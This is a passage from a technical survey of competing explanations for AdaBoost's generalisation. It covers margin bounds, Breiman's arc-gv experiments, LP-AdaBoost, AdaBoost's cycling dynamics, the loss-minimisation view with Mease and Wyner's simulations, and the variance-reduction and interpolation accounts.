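Breiman also had a theoretical reason to care about the minimum margin. He proved a margin bound in which it is the only feature of the margins that appears. If θ is the minimum margin, and not extremely small, then with probability at least 1 − δ

$$\text{generalisation error}\;\le\;O\!\left(\frac{\ln n\,\ln|H|}{n\theta^2}+\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}\right).$$

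The complexity term of 1998 is essentially the square root of this. Since the quantity under the root is below 1 whenever the bound is useful, losing the root makes the bound smaller. With a million base classifiers, a minimum margin of 1/2, and constants left out on both sides, the leading terms compare as follows:

| n | Breiman's bound | 1998 bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| 100,000 | 0.006 | 0.08 |
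| 1,000,000 | 0.0008 | 0.03 |

The polling argument behind the 1998 theorem makes it fairly easy to see why the square root disappears when no training example may have a small margin. Suppose a fixed poll of N base classifiers has a true probability ε of giving a new example a margin of θ/2 or less. If some training examples may have small margins too, the argument has to compare their frequency in the sample with the true probability, and Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a misleading sample to $e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$. If none may, the sample is misleading only when all n examples avoid an event of probability ε, which has a chance of at most $e^{-\varepsilon n}$. For n = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, the limits are 0.14 and about $10^{-43}$.

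The bound must cover up to $|H|^N$ polls, so ε must be roughly $N\ln|H|/n$ when no training example has a small margin, and roughly the square root of that in general. For a poll to get all n training examples right at once, N must be of order $\ln n/\theta^2$. Substituting this N into the first expression gives Breiman's rate.

*On the Margin Explanation of Boosting Algorithms* attributes to Breiman the further claim that the minimum margin governs generalisation. The reasoning is that the sharper of two bounds should be the better guide, and the only margin in that bound is the minimum margin, so an algorithm ought to maximise it.

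The inference has a gap, however, because Breiman's bound is sharper only when every training example has a good margin. Suppose that 9,999 of 10,000 examples have margins above 1/2 and one has a margin of 0.01. The 1998 bound barely changes, since it can use θ = 1/2 and add 1/10,000 for the exception. Breiman's bound has to use θ = 0.01, and its leading term rises from 0.05 to 127. One mislabelled email could do this to the bound for an otherwise excellent spam filter. Breiman's theorem remains correct, but later bounds reach a similar rate without requiring every training example to have a large margin.

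### Breiman's experiments

Breiman then compared AdaBoost with arc-gv, running each for 100 rounds. The base classifiers were decision trees grown by the tree-building program CART, and he pruned them all to the same number of leaves, which he took as the measure of a tree's complexity. Both margin bounds depend on the margins, the sample size and the complexity of the base classifiers. Since both algorithms also used the same data, the theory implied that any difference in test error should have come from the margins.

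In Reyzin and Schapire's summary, arc-gv produced "uniformly higher margins" than AdaBoost but did worse on the test data in almost every case. "Uniformly" matters because, if arc-gv had raised only the minimum margin, a defender of the 1998 theorem could have attributed the worse test error to the rest of the margin distribution. But when a vote has fewer training examples below every margin level θ, with the same n and the same H, its 1998 bound is lower whichever θ one chooses. Both theorems therefore gave arc-gv the better guarantee, although it made more mistakes on the test data.

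Breiman's result contradicts neither theorem, but it considerably weakens the claim that margins can be used to predict which of two voting classifiers will do better, because arc-gv is the algorithm one would design if one believed that claim. Breiman concluded only that the margin explanation was incomplete. His own explanation, in *Arcing Classifiers* (Breiman, 1998), was based on variance reduction.

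The design has a weak point unrelated to how leaves are counted. AdaBoost and arc-gv give their trees different voting weights, so after the opening rounds they also weight the training examples differently, and CART grows different trees for each. By round 100 the two ensembles share few trees. Arc-gv's extra errors could therefore come from its larger margins or from its different trees.

### The same base classifiers with new weights

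Adam Grove and Dale Schuurmans removed that difficulty by leaving the base classifiers alone. Grove and Schuurmans (1998), in *Boosting in the Limit*, started from the observation that finding the largest minimum margin is a linear programming problem, meaning one of maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints. For T base classifiers $h_1,\dots,h_T$ it reads

$$\text{maximise } \theta \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t h_t(x_i)\ge\theta \ \text{ for every } i,\qquad a_t\ge 0,\quad \sum_t a_t=1.$$

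Standard software solves this linear program exactly. LP-AdaBoost runs AdaBoost as usual, keeps the base classifiers it found, and replaces their voting weights with the program's solution. In the six-point example, it would replace AdaBoost's voting weights with equal ones.

LP-AdaBoost and its variants reached better minimum margins than AdaBoost but did not always generalise better. Grove and Schuurmans reported that "more often the opposite is true". They concluded that "no simple version of the minimum-margin story can be complete" and that why boosting works so well was still mostly an open question.

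This experiment improves on Breiman's in one respect, because each comparison keeps the training set and base classifiers the same and changes only the voting weights. More complex trees therefore cannot explain the result. The result also counts against the inference from Breiman's own bound, which for a fixed H and n gives the better guarantee to whichever vote has the larger minimum margin.

The linear program maximises only the smallest margin, however much that lowers the other margins. At a corner of the feasible region, where the usual solution methods stop, at least as many examples have exactly the minimum margin as there are base classifiers with nonzero weight. In the six-point example, all six points have it. According to Rudin and colleagues, AdaBoost had smaller minimum margins in the experiments but larger margins overall. The results therefore count against the minimum margin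 as an explanation but leave open whether the margin distribution does better. Other researchers returned to LP-AdaBoost in 2011 to study that question.

Grove and Schuurmans also ran AdaBoost for very many rounds, and its minimum margin rose slowly until it was almost as large as the linear program's. They wondered whether AdaBoost was just a "general, albeit very slow, LP solver". If so, AdaBoost and the algorithms designed to maximise the margin would approach the same minimum margin by different routes.

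### AdaBoost can settle below the largest minimum margin

*The Dynamics of AdaBoost* (Rudin, Daubechies and Schapire, 2004) showed that AdaBoost does not always reach the largest possible margin. The paper studied how the example weights move from one round to the next. The usual analysis tracks the sum that AdaBoost drives down, $\sum_i e^{-y_i\sum_t\alpha_t h_t(x_i)}$, but this sum is almost no guide to the size of the margins. If a vote gets every training example right, however narrowly, multiplying all its voting weights by an ever larger number sends the sum to zero and leaves the margins unchanged. So if AdaBoost reaches large margins, the reason must lie in the path it takes as it reduces the sum.

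In small problems AdaBoost often settles into a cycle. On the six points, it keeps choosing the same three stumps in the same order, and the weighted error in each round approaches $(3-\sqrt5)/4 \approx 0.191$. The three stumps therefore receive equal total weight in the long run, and the minimum margin converges to 1/3, the best possible. Rudin and her co-authors proved that AdaBoost ends in such a cycle, with the largest minimum margin, whenever there are three examples and three base classifiers that each get a different example wrong. The six points reduce to this case because each of the three stumps classifies points 1, 2 and 6 either all correctly or all incorrectly, and the same is true of points 3 and 4.

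The counterexample has eight training examples and eight base classifiers. With classifier weights of 2, 3, 4, 1, 2, 2, 1 and 1 sixteenths, every example has a margin of 3/8, and no weighted vote achieves a larger minimum margin. AdaBoost, started with equal example weights, can fall into a cycle that uses only the first three classifiers. Seven of the examples are each misclassified by exactly one of the three, so their margins converge to 1/3. All three classify the eighth example correctly, and its weight goes to zero.

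AdaBoost misses the better vote because it chooses greedily, taking the base classifier with the largest edge (weighted accuracy minus weighted error) under the current example weights. In each round of the cycle, the chosen classifier has an edge of 0.618, and none of the five unused ones ever exceeds 0.603. Averaged over the three rounds, though, four of those five have an edge of 4/9, while the three in use have only 1/3.

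The loss in this example is small, 0.333 against 0.375. How large can it get? Schapire, Freund, Bartlett and Lee had shown that AdaBoost reaches at least half of ρ, and Gunnar Rätsch and Manfred Warmuth raised this slightly, to

$$\Upsilon(\rho)=\frac{-\ln(1-\rho^2)}{\ln\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}}.$$

Rudin, Schapire and Daubechies proved in 2006 that no better guarantee is possible if the weak learner may return any base classifier with an edge of at least ρ, not just the best one.

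| Largest possible minimum margin ρ | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What AdaBoost is sure to reach, Υ(ρ) | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.46 |

The condition on the weak learner is realistic, because programs such as CART grow a tree one split at a time and do not search all trees for the best. The 2004 paper describes a case with four examples and five base classifiers. AdaBoost reaches the maximum margin of 1/2 there if it always receives the best base classifier, but it can get stuck at 1/3 if it receives merely adequate ones.

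This strengthens Breiman's comparison, since AdaBoost and arc-gv can differ in their final minimum margin, not only in their speed. In 2004 Schapire, who had helped to write the margin explanation, put his name to the statement that "the margins do not tell the whole story". The 2012 paper *On the Convergence Properties of Optimal AdaBoost*, by Belanich and Ortiz, went further and set margin maximisation aside as a goal, because it "did not turn out to be a good idea" in the experiments of Breiman and of Grove and Schuurmans.

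Whether AdaBoost always ends in a cycle remained an open question for longer. The 2004 paper contains a run that drifts in and out of cycles for more than 13,000 rounds before it seems to settle, and Rudin, Schapire and Daubechies posed the general question formally at a conference in 2012. Wang (2026), in *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs*, proved that it does not, using a training set of 2,500 examples, eight base classifiers and ρ = 1/5. The construction joins two small problems. After an initial stretch, AdaBoost works in bursts of five rounds, each on whichever problem currently offers the larger advantage. Both problems approach the same cycle, but each burst multiplies the remaining distance by about 0.31 in one and 0.45 in the other, and the ratio of the logarithms of these factors is irrational. The share of bursts spent on each problem therefore tends to an irrational number,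 whereas in a cycle it would tend to a rational one. The language model GPT-5.4 Pro produced the key technical arguments, with Claude Opus 4.6 as critic.

This has limited bearing on the margins dispute, because the vote's margins can converge even if the example weights never settle into a cycle. Belanich and Ortiz had already proved such convergence under certain conditions, including that ties between base classifiers eventually stop occurring. The new result does mean that AdaBoost's final minimum margin cannot always be worked out by finding its cycle.

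### AdaBoost against itself

If the weak learner's target controls AdaBoost's final minimum margin, one can vary the margin without using a second algorithm. Rudin and colleagues did this in 2006. They drew 300 training examples, each a string of 800 random signs, and labelled each one by the majority of its first 51 signs. The base classifiers were the 800 coordinates and their opposites. In one standard run of AdaBoost, the weak learner always returned the best base classifier. In eight other runs, it returned the one whose average winnings came closest to a preset target, which by their theorem determines the minimum margin that AdaBoost approaches. After 3,000 rounds, runs with larger margins had lower error on 10,000 new examples, and the standard run had the lowest error.

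So in some settings a larger minimum margin goes with lower test error, as the theory predicts. I would not put much weight on this evidence as an answer to Breiman, though.

A low target makes the weak learner skip the coordinates that carry information about the label, so those runs had worse base classifiers as well as smaller margins. Rudin and her co-authors also noted that the standard run already had the lower error before its margin settled.

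### The argument, premise by premise

Breiman's case against the margin explanation rests on four premises, and later replies have attacked three of them.

| Premise | Later reply |
|---|---|
| If margins explain boosting, then larger margins should mean fewer errors on new data, given the same sample size and equally complex base classifiers | This fails if "larger margins" means only a larger minimum margin, because the whole margin distribution counts |
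| Arc-gv had larger margins than AdaBoost | With decision stumps as base classifiers, arc-gv had the larger minimum margin but a worse margin distribution |
| The sample size and the complexity of the base classifiers were the same for both | Arc-gv's trees had as many leaves as AdaBoost's but were deeper, as Reyzin and Schapire found when they repeated the experiments |
| Arc-gv made more errors on new data | None; the repeated experiments agreed |

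If all four premises hold, margins cannot explain boosting's success. Rejecting any one of them blocks Breiman's argument, but a defender of margins needs two replies to answer all the evidence. The reply about tree depth does not answer Grove and Schuurmans, who compared votes over identical base classifiers. The reply about the margin distribution answers them, but not Breiman's original runs, in which arc-gv's margins were higher throughout.

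## The statistical view of boosting as loss minimisation

Breiman's experiments suggested that large margins did not fully explain why boosting generalises, but they did not provide another explanation. Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2000), three statisticians at Stanford, proposed one that did not start from margins. In *Additive Logistic Regression*, they argued that AdaBoost fits a probability model, one term per round, and that the model is close to one that statisticians had used for decades. Their account became the mainstream view of boosting among statisticians.

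### Deriving AdaBoost from a loss

Let $F(x) = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t(x)$ be the sum of votes before dividing by the total voting weight, so yF(x) is the margin times that weight. The exponential loss is the average of $e^{-yF(x)}$ over the training examples. An example with yF = 2 contributes 0.14, one on the boundary contributes 1, and one with yF = −2 contributes 7.4. Every misclassified example contributes at least 1, so the loss is never below the training error.

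Suppose AdaBoost is about to add a term αh to the current sum F. Its example weights are proportional to $e^{-yF(x)}$, so if h has weighted error ε, the new term multiplies the loss by

$$(1-\varepsilon)e^{-\alpha} + \varepsilon e^{\alpha}.$$

For any positive α this factor is smallest when ε is smallest, so the best base classifier to add is the one with the lowest weighted error. Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives $e^{2\alpha} = (1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$, or

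$$\alpha = \tfrac12 \ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon},$$

which is AdaBoost's voting weight. With this α the factor is $2\sqrt{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}$. In the six-point example the loss goes from 1 to 0.75, 0.60 and 0.47 over the three rounds. The training error is zero by then but the loss is not, so AdaBoost still has something to reduce. It never goes back to adjust the earlier voting weights, a style of fitting that statisticians call stagewise.

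Breiman, and separately Schapire with Yoram Singer, had already connected AdaBoost with this loss. Friedman and colleagues added an interpretation of F. Consider one email x that is spam with probability p. Its expected loss is $p e^{-F} + (1-p)e^{F}$, which is lowest at

$$F(x) = \tfrac12 \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

This is half the log-odds of the label, so a 90% chance of spam corresponds to F = 1.10 and an even chance to F = 0. Inverting the formula turns any F into an estimated probability, $1/(1+e^{-2F})$. The paper takes its title from logistic regression, the standard statistical model in which the log-odds is a sum of terms.

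Logistic regression normally uses the loss $\ln(1+e^{-2yF})$, which has the same minimiser as the exponential loss but penalises bad mistakes less. An example with yF = −3 contributes about 20 to the exponential loss and about 6 to the logistic loss. Friedman and his co-authors built LogitBoost, an algorithm that minimises the logistic loss, and statisticians expected it to cope better with noisy labels.

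### What the view implies about overfitting

The 1998 margin bound does not depend on the number of rounds. In the statistical view, however, each round adds a term to a model, and a model with too many terms eventually fits noise. The natural remedy is to regularise it, as statisticians do with any flexible model, by keeping each term simple, taking small steps or stopping early.

The best tree size depends on the problem. Each stump uses one feature, so a sum of stumps suits problems whose log-odds is a sum of functions of single features. Friedman and colleagues simulated one such problem, in which the class depended on the squared distance from the origin in ten dimensions. After 800 rounds, three boosting variants that let each tree return a graded score had an error of 5.4% with stumps and 7.2% with eight-leaf trees. The original AdaBoost made about twice as many errors as these variants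 when it used stumps, and unlike them it did much better with larger trees. In another simulation, the classes depended on products of features, and the lowest error with stumps was 35%, compared with 13% with eight-leaf trees.

Shrinkage means taking smaller steps by multiplying each voting weight by a constant such as 0.1. A full AdaBoost step always raises the latest base classifier's weighted error to 50%. A step one tenth as long raises an error of 30% only to 32%, so the weak learner may well choose the same base classifier again. The vote then grows slowly, and a new base classifier enters only when it has become about as useful as those already in the vote.

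The 2000 paper contains a case of overfitting. It used 400 examples from each of two classes that overlap so much that no classifier can have an error below 25%. With stumps, the test error began to rise slowly after about 50 rounds. In a published comment, Breiman called this the first convincing example of overfitting he had seen, but pointed to hundreds of datasets on which AdaBoost had not overfitted. Adding variables to a logistic regression normally leads to overfitting eventually, and he found that the paper did not explain why AdaBoost should be different.

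In their answer, Friedman and colleagues put most of the resistance down to the way people measure error. Their illustration uses a fixed set of points, a training label for each, and a dial a that moves the estimated probabilities from 1/2 (a = 0) towards certainty in the training labels (a = 1). If new labels for the same points disagree with the training labels 10% of the time, the results are:

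| Setting of the dial a | 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential loss on new labels | 0.60 | 1.47 | 4.49 |
| Error on new labels | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The probabilities overfit badly while the error rate stays the same, because the error depends only on the sign of F. This is a good reason for the test error not to rise, but it does not explain why the test error fell on the "letter" dataset.

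### Consistency, and how much a limit can explain

Theorists then asked whether boosting finds the best possible classifier when it has enough data. A problem's Bayes error is the lowest error any classifier can have on it, and a learning method is consistent if its error approaches the Bayes error as n grows. AdaBoost without stopping is not consistent in at least one case. Wenxin Jiang showed that with a single feature it ends up agreeing with the nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training example. If chance flips 10% of all labels, that rule errs 18% of the time however large n is.

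The positive results therefore came with stopping conditions.

- In 2004 Jiang proved that, under regularity conditions, the run of AdaBoost passes through classifiers whose error approaches the Bayes error. His theorem guarantees that a good stopping time exists but does not identify it.
- In 2005 Tong Zhang and Bin Yu proved consistency for boosting with restricted step sizes. The total length of the steps has to grow without limit as n grows, but slowly enough relative to n.
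- In 2007 Peter Bartlett and Mikhail Traskin proved it for AdaBoost itself, stopped after $n^a$ rounds for any fixed a between 0 and 1. The base classifiers need a finite VC dimension, and votes over them must be able to approximate the best classifier.

These theorems are correct and answer Jiang's negative example, but they are much less useful for explaining a particular run. On "letter", with 16,000 training examples, 1000 rounds is $n^{0.71}$, so the famous run counts as early stopping. A run of 14,000 rounds would count too, since it is below $n^{0.99}$. A condition on how the number of rounds grows with n rules out almost nothing at a single value of n. Consistency also does not bound the error at that n, and many methods that behave nothing like boosting are consistent. Chinot, Kuchelmeister and colleagues (2021) note in *AdaBoost and robust one-bit compressed sensing* that theory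 based on early stopping cannot explain good performance when boosting continues long after the training error has reached zero.

### A path that ends at the largest margin

The statistical view leads back to margins if one keeps minimising the loss. Suppose we choose, from all votes over H with total voting weight at most c, one with the lowest exponential loss. Raising c from zero traces a path of votes, and a small c means strong regularisation. The limit on total weight is called an L1 constraint because it applies to the sum of the weights' absolute values. According to Bühlmann and Hothorn's review *Boosting Algorithms* (2007), Hastie and his co-authors were the first to point out the relation between boosting and L1 regularisation.

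Saharon Rosset, Ji Zhu and Hastie showed in 2004 where the path ends. Suppose some vote classifies all the training data correctly, so that the largest possible minimum margin ρ is positive. A vote with total weight c and minimum margin θ has an exponential loss of at least $e^{-c\theta}/n$, from its worst example alone. The vote with the largest minimum margin has a loss of at most $e^{-c\rho}$. The loss minimiser cannot do worse than that, so its own minimum margin satisfies

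$$\theta \;\ge\; \rho - \frac{\ln n}{c}.$$

With 10,000 examples, a total weight c of 92 brings the minimum margin within 0.1 of the maximum, and a total weight of 921 brings it within 0.01. As c grows, the largest losses dominate the average over all examples, so the average depends almost entirely on the smallest margin.

Boosting with small steps follows this path approximately. The match is not exact in general, because the constrained solution sometimes has to take weight away from a base classifier, which ordinary boosting never does. Both still approach the largest minimum margin. Matus Telgarsky proved this in 2013, with convergence rates, for boosting with suitably small steps and a family of losses that includes the exponential and the logistic. On the eight-example problem where full-step AdaBoost can get stuck at a margin of 1/3, short enough steps bring it arbitrarily close to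 the maximum of 3/8.

So a vote with the largest minimum margin is the least regularised point on the path. The statistical view gives no reason to expect that point to be the best, so the poor results of arc-gv and LP-AdaBoost, which both try to maximise the minimum margin directly, are unsurprising. But by the same reasoning, long runs of AdaBoost should also do badly, and often they do not.

Small-step AdaBoost can also generalise well without early stopping. Chinot and colleagues used its link to large margins to bound its error for a finite number of examples, n. They assumed at least as many features as examples, a true rule that depends mostly on a few features, and a small share of wrong labels. Under those conditions, the error of any vote whose minimum margin is at least half the largest possible shrinks towards zero as n grows.

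### Mease and Wyner's simulations

In *Evidence Contrary to the Statistical View of Boosting* (2008), David Mease and Abraham Wyner tested the practical advice that statisticians had drawn from this view. They used simulated data, so they knew the Bayes error. In their main design, each example had 20 features drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The label was + when the first five features added up to more than 2.5 and − otherwise, and 10% of the labels were then flipped at random. The boundary is a sum of single-feature terms, the case for which the 2000 paper recommended stumps. They trained on 200 examples for 1000 rounds and repeated the experiment 100 times.

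AdaBoost with eight-leaf trees had an average test error of 24.6%. It was still improving at the end. Each of the standard precautions made it worse:

| Change to AdaBoost with eight-leaf trees | Increase in test error | Worse in |
|---|---|---|
| Stumps instead of eight-leaf trees | 3.1 points | 96 of 100 runs |
| LogitBoost instead of AdaBoost | 3.1 points | 96 of 100 |
| Steps one tenth as long | 2.1 points | 95 of 100 |
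| At least 15 training examples in every leaf | 0.5 points | 67 of 100 |

Without label noise the result reversed, and stumps beat larger trees in 81 of 100 runs, by an average of 0.9 points. Larger trees had helped when the labels were noisy, which is where the conventional advice was to avoid them.

To examine early stopping, Mease and Wyner used an example they called somewhat absurd. They labelled each of 5,000 examples + with probability 0.2 regardless of its features, so the best classifier always predicts − and errs 20% of the time. With 256-leaf trees, the test error was 21.2% after one round, rose for a while, and then fell to 20.0% by round 1000, although the vote fitted every training label. A rule that stopped at the first sign of overfitting would have ended the run in the early rounds, when test error was highest.

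In the main design, the exponential loss on held-out examples was a poor guide to when to stop boosting. It rose from the start, so a rule based on it would have ended training after one round, when further rounds would have reduced the error substantially. After ten rounds, almost all the estimated probabilities were above 0.99 or below 0.01, although every true probability was 0.1 or 0.9.

Mease and Wyner repeated all their experiments with a second design, in which the label depends on which of ten strips the first feature falls in. Most results were the same, but shrinkage gave lower error than boosting without it at round 1000, and higher error only in longer runs. They offered no theory of their own beyond suggesting that boosting averages away some of its noise.

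### The replies

The journal printed the paper with six replies and a rejoinder. Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani objected that several of the ten claims under attack were not theirs. They reran the paper's main simulation, found that stumps with short steps beat both versions of the eight-leaf trees, and asked which method anyone would choose after seeing the graph of the results. But they admitted they were not sure why full-step trees beat full-step stumps. Mease and Wyner replied that the winning stumps also overfitted and stayed ahead only if boosting stopped before about round 600. Nobody knows the best stopping time in advance, so a fair comparison has to account for having to estimate it.

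Peter Bühlmann and Bin Yu thought the simulation's design explained the results. The probability of a + jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 at the boundary, so the log-odds is not a sum of single-feature terms, even though the boundary is defined by such a sum. They proposed a smooth alternative with 100 training examples, and stumps beat the eight-leaf trees, but they ran it only once. When Mease and Wyner averaged 100 runs of the same model, the stumps overfitted, the trees did not, and the trees had the lower error at round 1000. Bühlmann and Yu's stronger objection was that most of the differences were only a few points and that LogitBoost, stopped early, came within a point of AdaBoost with less computation.

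Kristin Bennett, who works on optimisation, found that part of the evidence against LogitBoost came from a numerical fault. In the second design, its steps became too long for the tiny remaining loss around round 375, and its test error rose from then on. When stopped at the same training loss as AdaBoost, LogitBoost showed no overfitting.

Peter Bickel and Ya'acov Ritov produced a counterexample with 500 training points on five circles in the plane. AdaBoost with eight-leaf trees did well for some tens of rounds, then got steadily worse, and after 800 rounds it was barely better than the nearest-neighbour rule. To their surprise, the overfitting went away when they added eight irrelevant features. Mease and Wyner had expected this, since they thought overfitting occurred mainly in problems with one or two dimensions, which people don't use boosting for.

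In their reply, Freund and Schapire argued that estimating probabilities is harder than classifying, so a method can estimate probabilities poorly and still classify well. They attributed the better performance of eight-leaf trees over stumps to the trees' larger margins, which can outweigh their greater complexity. Bennett's measurements fit this explanation on the noisy data. On the noise-free data, the larger trees again had larger margins, but stumps did as well or better. The margin theory can explain that result too, by giving more weight to complexity, but only after the fact.

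Andreas Buja and Werner Stuetzle recalled a 2002 experiment by Wyner that tests the role of the loss more directly than any of the simulations. Wyner doubled every voting weight that AdaBoost computed. Replacing α with 2α in the factor $(1-\varepsilon)e^{-\alpha}+\varepsilon e^{\alpha}$ gives ε + (1 − ε) = 1, so the exponential loss stays constant. With C4.5 trees as base classifiers, this version performed as well on average as ordinary AdaBoost. Buja and Stuetzle inferred that with large trees, minimising the loss may matter little and boosting may succeed by reducing variance, as Breiman had believed.

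## The averaging view: variance reduction and interpolating classifiers

In "Arcing Classifiers" (1998), Breiman argued that a decision tree is a good classifier except that it is too sensitive to the particular training sample, and that a vote over many trees averages this sensitivity away. His own explanation of boosting therefore needed neither margins nor a loss function. Abraham Wyner and three co-authors later developed the same idea into a more specific account, in which a long run of AdaBoost is an average of shorter runs that each fit the training data perfectly.

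### Bias and variance for a classifier

The terms bias and variance come from the prediction of numbers. Over many independent training samples, a method's expected squared error splits into noise, bias (how far the average prediction is from the truth) and variance (how much the predictions scatter around their average). Averaging the predictions removes the variance and leaves the bias unchanged, so it never increases the expected squared error.

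Class labels can't be averaged like numbers, so Breiman needed new definitions of bias and variance. He considered the vote of classifiers trained by the same method on many independent samples. The method is unbiased at a point x if the vote picks the label that is more likely there. Breiman called the method's excess over the Bayes error its variance at unbiased points and its bias at all others. For example, if an email of a certain kind is spam with probability 0.9, and 60% of the trees call it spam, the vote is right and the method is unbiased there. A single tree is correct with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58, which is 0.32 below the best possible accuracy of 0.9, and this difference counts as variance.

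Measuring this requires an unlimited supply of samples, so Breiman used artificial problems. For each problem, he drew 100 training sets of 300 examples and combined 50 CART trees by voting. The table gives bias and variance in percentage points.

| Problem | Bayes error | Single tree: bias, variance | Bagging: bias, variance | AdaBoost: bias, variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waveform | 13.2 | 1.7, 14.1 | 1.4, 5.3 | 1.0, 3.6 |
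| Twonorm | 2.3 | 0.1, 19.6 | 0.1, 5.0 | 1.2, 1.3 |
| Threenorm | 10.5 | 1.4, 20.9 | 1.3, 8.6 | 1.4, 6.9 |
| Ringnorm | 1.3 | 1.5, 18.5 | 1.4, 8.3 | 1.1, 4.5 |

Nearly all of a single tree's avoidable error was variance, and AdaBoost removed more of it than bagging did.

Breiman suspected that AdaBoost's exact formulas mattered little. He tested a crude substitute, arc-x4, which weights each example in proportion to $1 + m^4$, where $m$ is the number of earlier trees that misclassified it, and gives every tree an equal vote. On the "letter" data, with 50 trees, the test error was 3.4% for AdaBoost, 4.0% for arc-x4 and 6.4% for bagging. Over eleven datasets, AdaBoost and arc-x4 performed similarly. Random resampling did not matter either, since AdaBoost did about as well when Breiman passed the weights directly to CART instead of drawing his usual weighted random sample for each tree. Bagging,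 however, depends entirely on randomness to make its trees differ.

He ended the paper by admitting that the bias-variance setting "does not give a convincing explanation for why arcing works".

### Why the definitions are disputed

A vote over classifiers can be less accurate than its members. Suppose the true label at some point is certain, and a method predicts it correctly when trained on 40% of the possible samples and predicts the wrong one when trained on the rest. A single classifier is then wrong at that point 60% of the time, while a majority vote over classifiers trained on all the possible samples is always wrong there.

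Breiman's definitions make this a bias of 60 points and a variance of zero, although voting would raise the error to 100%. In 1995, Eun Bae Kong and Thomas Dietterich had proposed defining bias as the excess error of the vote, here 100 points, and variance as whatever remains, here −40. The two splits always have the same total. Breiman's variance is never negative, but only Kong and Dietterich's bias always equals the excess error left after voting. The squared-error decomposition has both properties. Schapire and colleagues suspected that no equally satisfying decomposition exists for classification.

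### Boosting stumps on "ringnorm"

In their 1998 reply, Schapire and colleagues ran boosting on Breiman's artificial problems with decision stumps, whose main weakness is bias. One problem, "ringnorm", has 20 features and two classes. One class is a round cloud of points, and the other is a cloud twice as wide with nearly the same centre. The best boundary is roughly a sphere, so a stump's single cut does little better than guessing. Schapire and colleagues trained on 300 examples, repeated each run 1000 times and estimated bias and variance under both definitions.

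| Stumps on "ringnorm" | One stump | Bagging | Boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test error | 40.6% | 41.4% | 12.2% |
| Bias, variance (Kong and Dietterich) | 46.9, −7.9 | 46.9, −7.1 | 4.1, 6.6 |
| Bias, variance (Breiman) | 32.3, 6.7 | 37.6, 2.2 | 2.7, 8.0 |

Boosting cut the error by more than two thirds while the variance rose under both definitions. The paper did not test whether the rise was statistically significant, but its argument doesn't depend on that, because removing at most 7 points of variance cannot account for a gain of 28 points. Results on other problems supported Breiman. On "twonorm", most of a stump's error was variance, and boosting removed nearly all of that variance.

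The results with stumps also weakened Breiman's rule for when boosting fails. He had found that neither bagging nor boosting helped linear discriminant analysis, a classical method that separates classes with a plane, and he thought this was because the method is stable, meaning that it changes little from sample to sample. Stumps are fairly stable too, yet boosting improved them greatly.

The second counterexample has seven bits and a label that is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each bit independently matches the label 90% of the time. The base learner picks the single bit that best predicts the label on its training data. A single bit is wrong 10% of the time, and a majority vote of all seven is wrong about 0.3% of the time, which is the best possible. Over independent samples each bit is equally likely to be picked, so the bias is zero and the variance is about 9.7 points. This should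 be ideal for bagging, but with 500 training examples bagging still had an error of 5.6% after 200 rounds, while boosting reached 0.6%.

Bagging did badly because in any one sample a few bits happen to agree with the label slightly more often, and most resamples of that sample favour the same few. With AdaBoost's reweighting, the learner cannot pick the same bit twice in a row. This example is a weaker objection to Breiman than "ringnorm", because the base learner had no bias to remove, so boosting's whole gain was a reduction in variance. But it does show that how much variance a vote removes depends on how the algorithm chooses the voters, and the decomposition does not explain that dependence.

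### A long run as an average of shorter ones

Random forests, which Breiman introduced in 2001, use randomness to make their trees differ. Each tree is grown to full depth on a random resample of the data and can choose from only a random subset of the features at each split. The trees vote equally, and no step minimises a loss over the whole forest. Breiman conjectured that "in its later stages AdaBoost is emulating a random forest".

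An interpolating classifier fits every training label, including the wrong ones. *Explaining the Success of AdaBoost and Random Forests as Interpolating Classifiers* (Wyner, Olson and colleagues, 2015) argues that its performance on noisy data depends on how much of the surrounding space each mislabelled point causes it to misclassify. Statisticians usually expect interpolating classifiers to do badly on such data, as the nearest-neighbour rule does.

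One of their illustrations allows an exact count. Suppose + is the better prediction everywhere in a square, but a quarter of the labels come out as −. There are 20 evenly spread training points, 5 of them labelled −. Trees split midway between neighbouring training values, so they can divide the square into 20 × 20 cells. All of the following classifiers fit the training data:

- The best one predicts − only in the 5 cells that contain a − point, which is 1.25% of the square.
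- One that uses a single feature has to give up 5 whole columns, or 25%.
- A vote over stumps, which adds up one function per feature, may predict − wherever a bad column crosses a bad row. That is 25 cells, or 6.25%.

With n points, p features and a fraction q of minority labels, the best interpolating classifier is wrong on a share $q\,n^{1-p}$ of the space. With two or more features, this share goes to zero as n grows, so a classifier can fit every label and still be consistent. With one feature, the share stays at q, which agrees with Jiang's finding that AdaBoost on a single feature eventually becomes the nearest-neighbour rule. The share for stumps, q² in two dimensions, does not shrink either.

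The count concerns what an interpolating classifier could do, and it remains to explain why AdaBoost should find a good one. Wyner and colleagues split a run of 1000 rounds into ten blocks of 100,

$$F_{1000}(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{10} B_j(x), \qquad B_j(x) = \sum_{t=100(j-1)+1}^{100j} \alpha_t h_t(x).$$

The sign of each $B_j$ is itself a classifier. The first is AdaBoost stopped after 100 rounds. The second is AdaBoost started from the example weights at the end of the first block, and so on. If every block fits the training data perfectly, the full vote is an average of ten interpolating classifiers. Where the blocks make different mistakes, those mistakes cancel, and the regions around mislabelled points shrink. They call the result "spiked-smooth" because it is smooth in most places, with a narrow spike at each mislabelled point.

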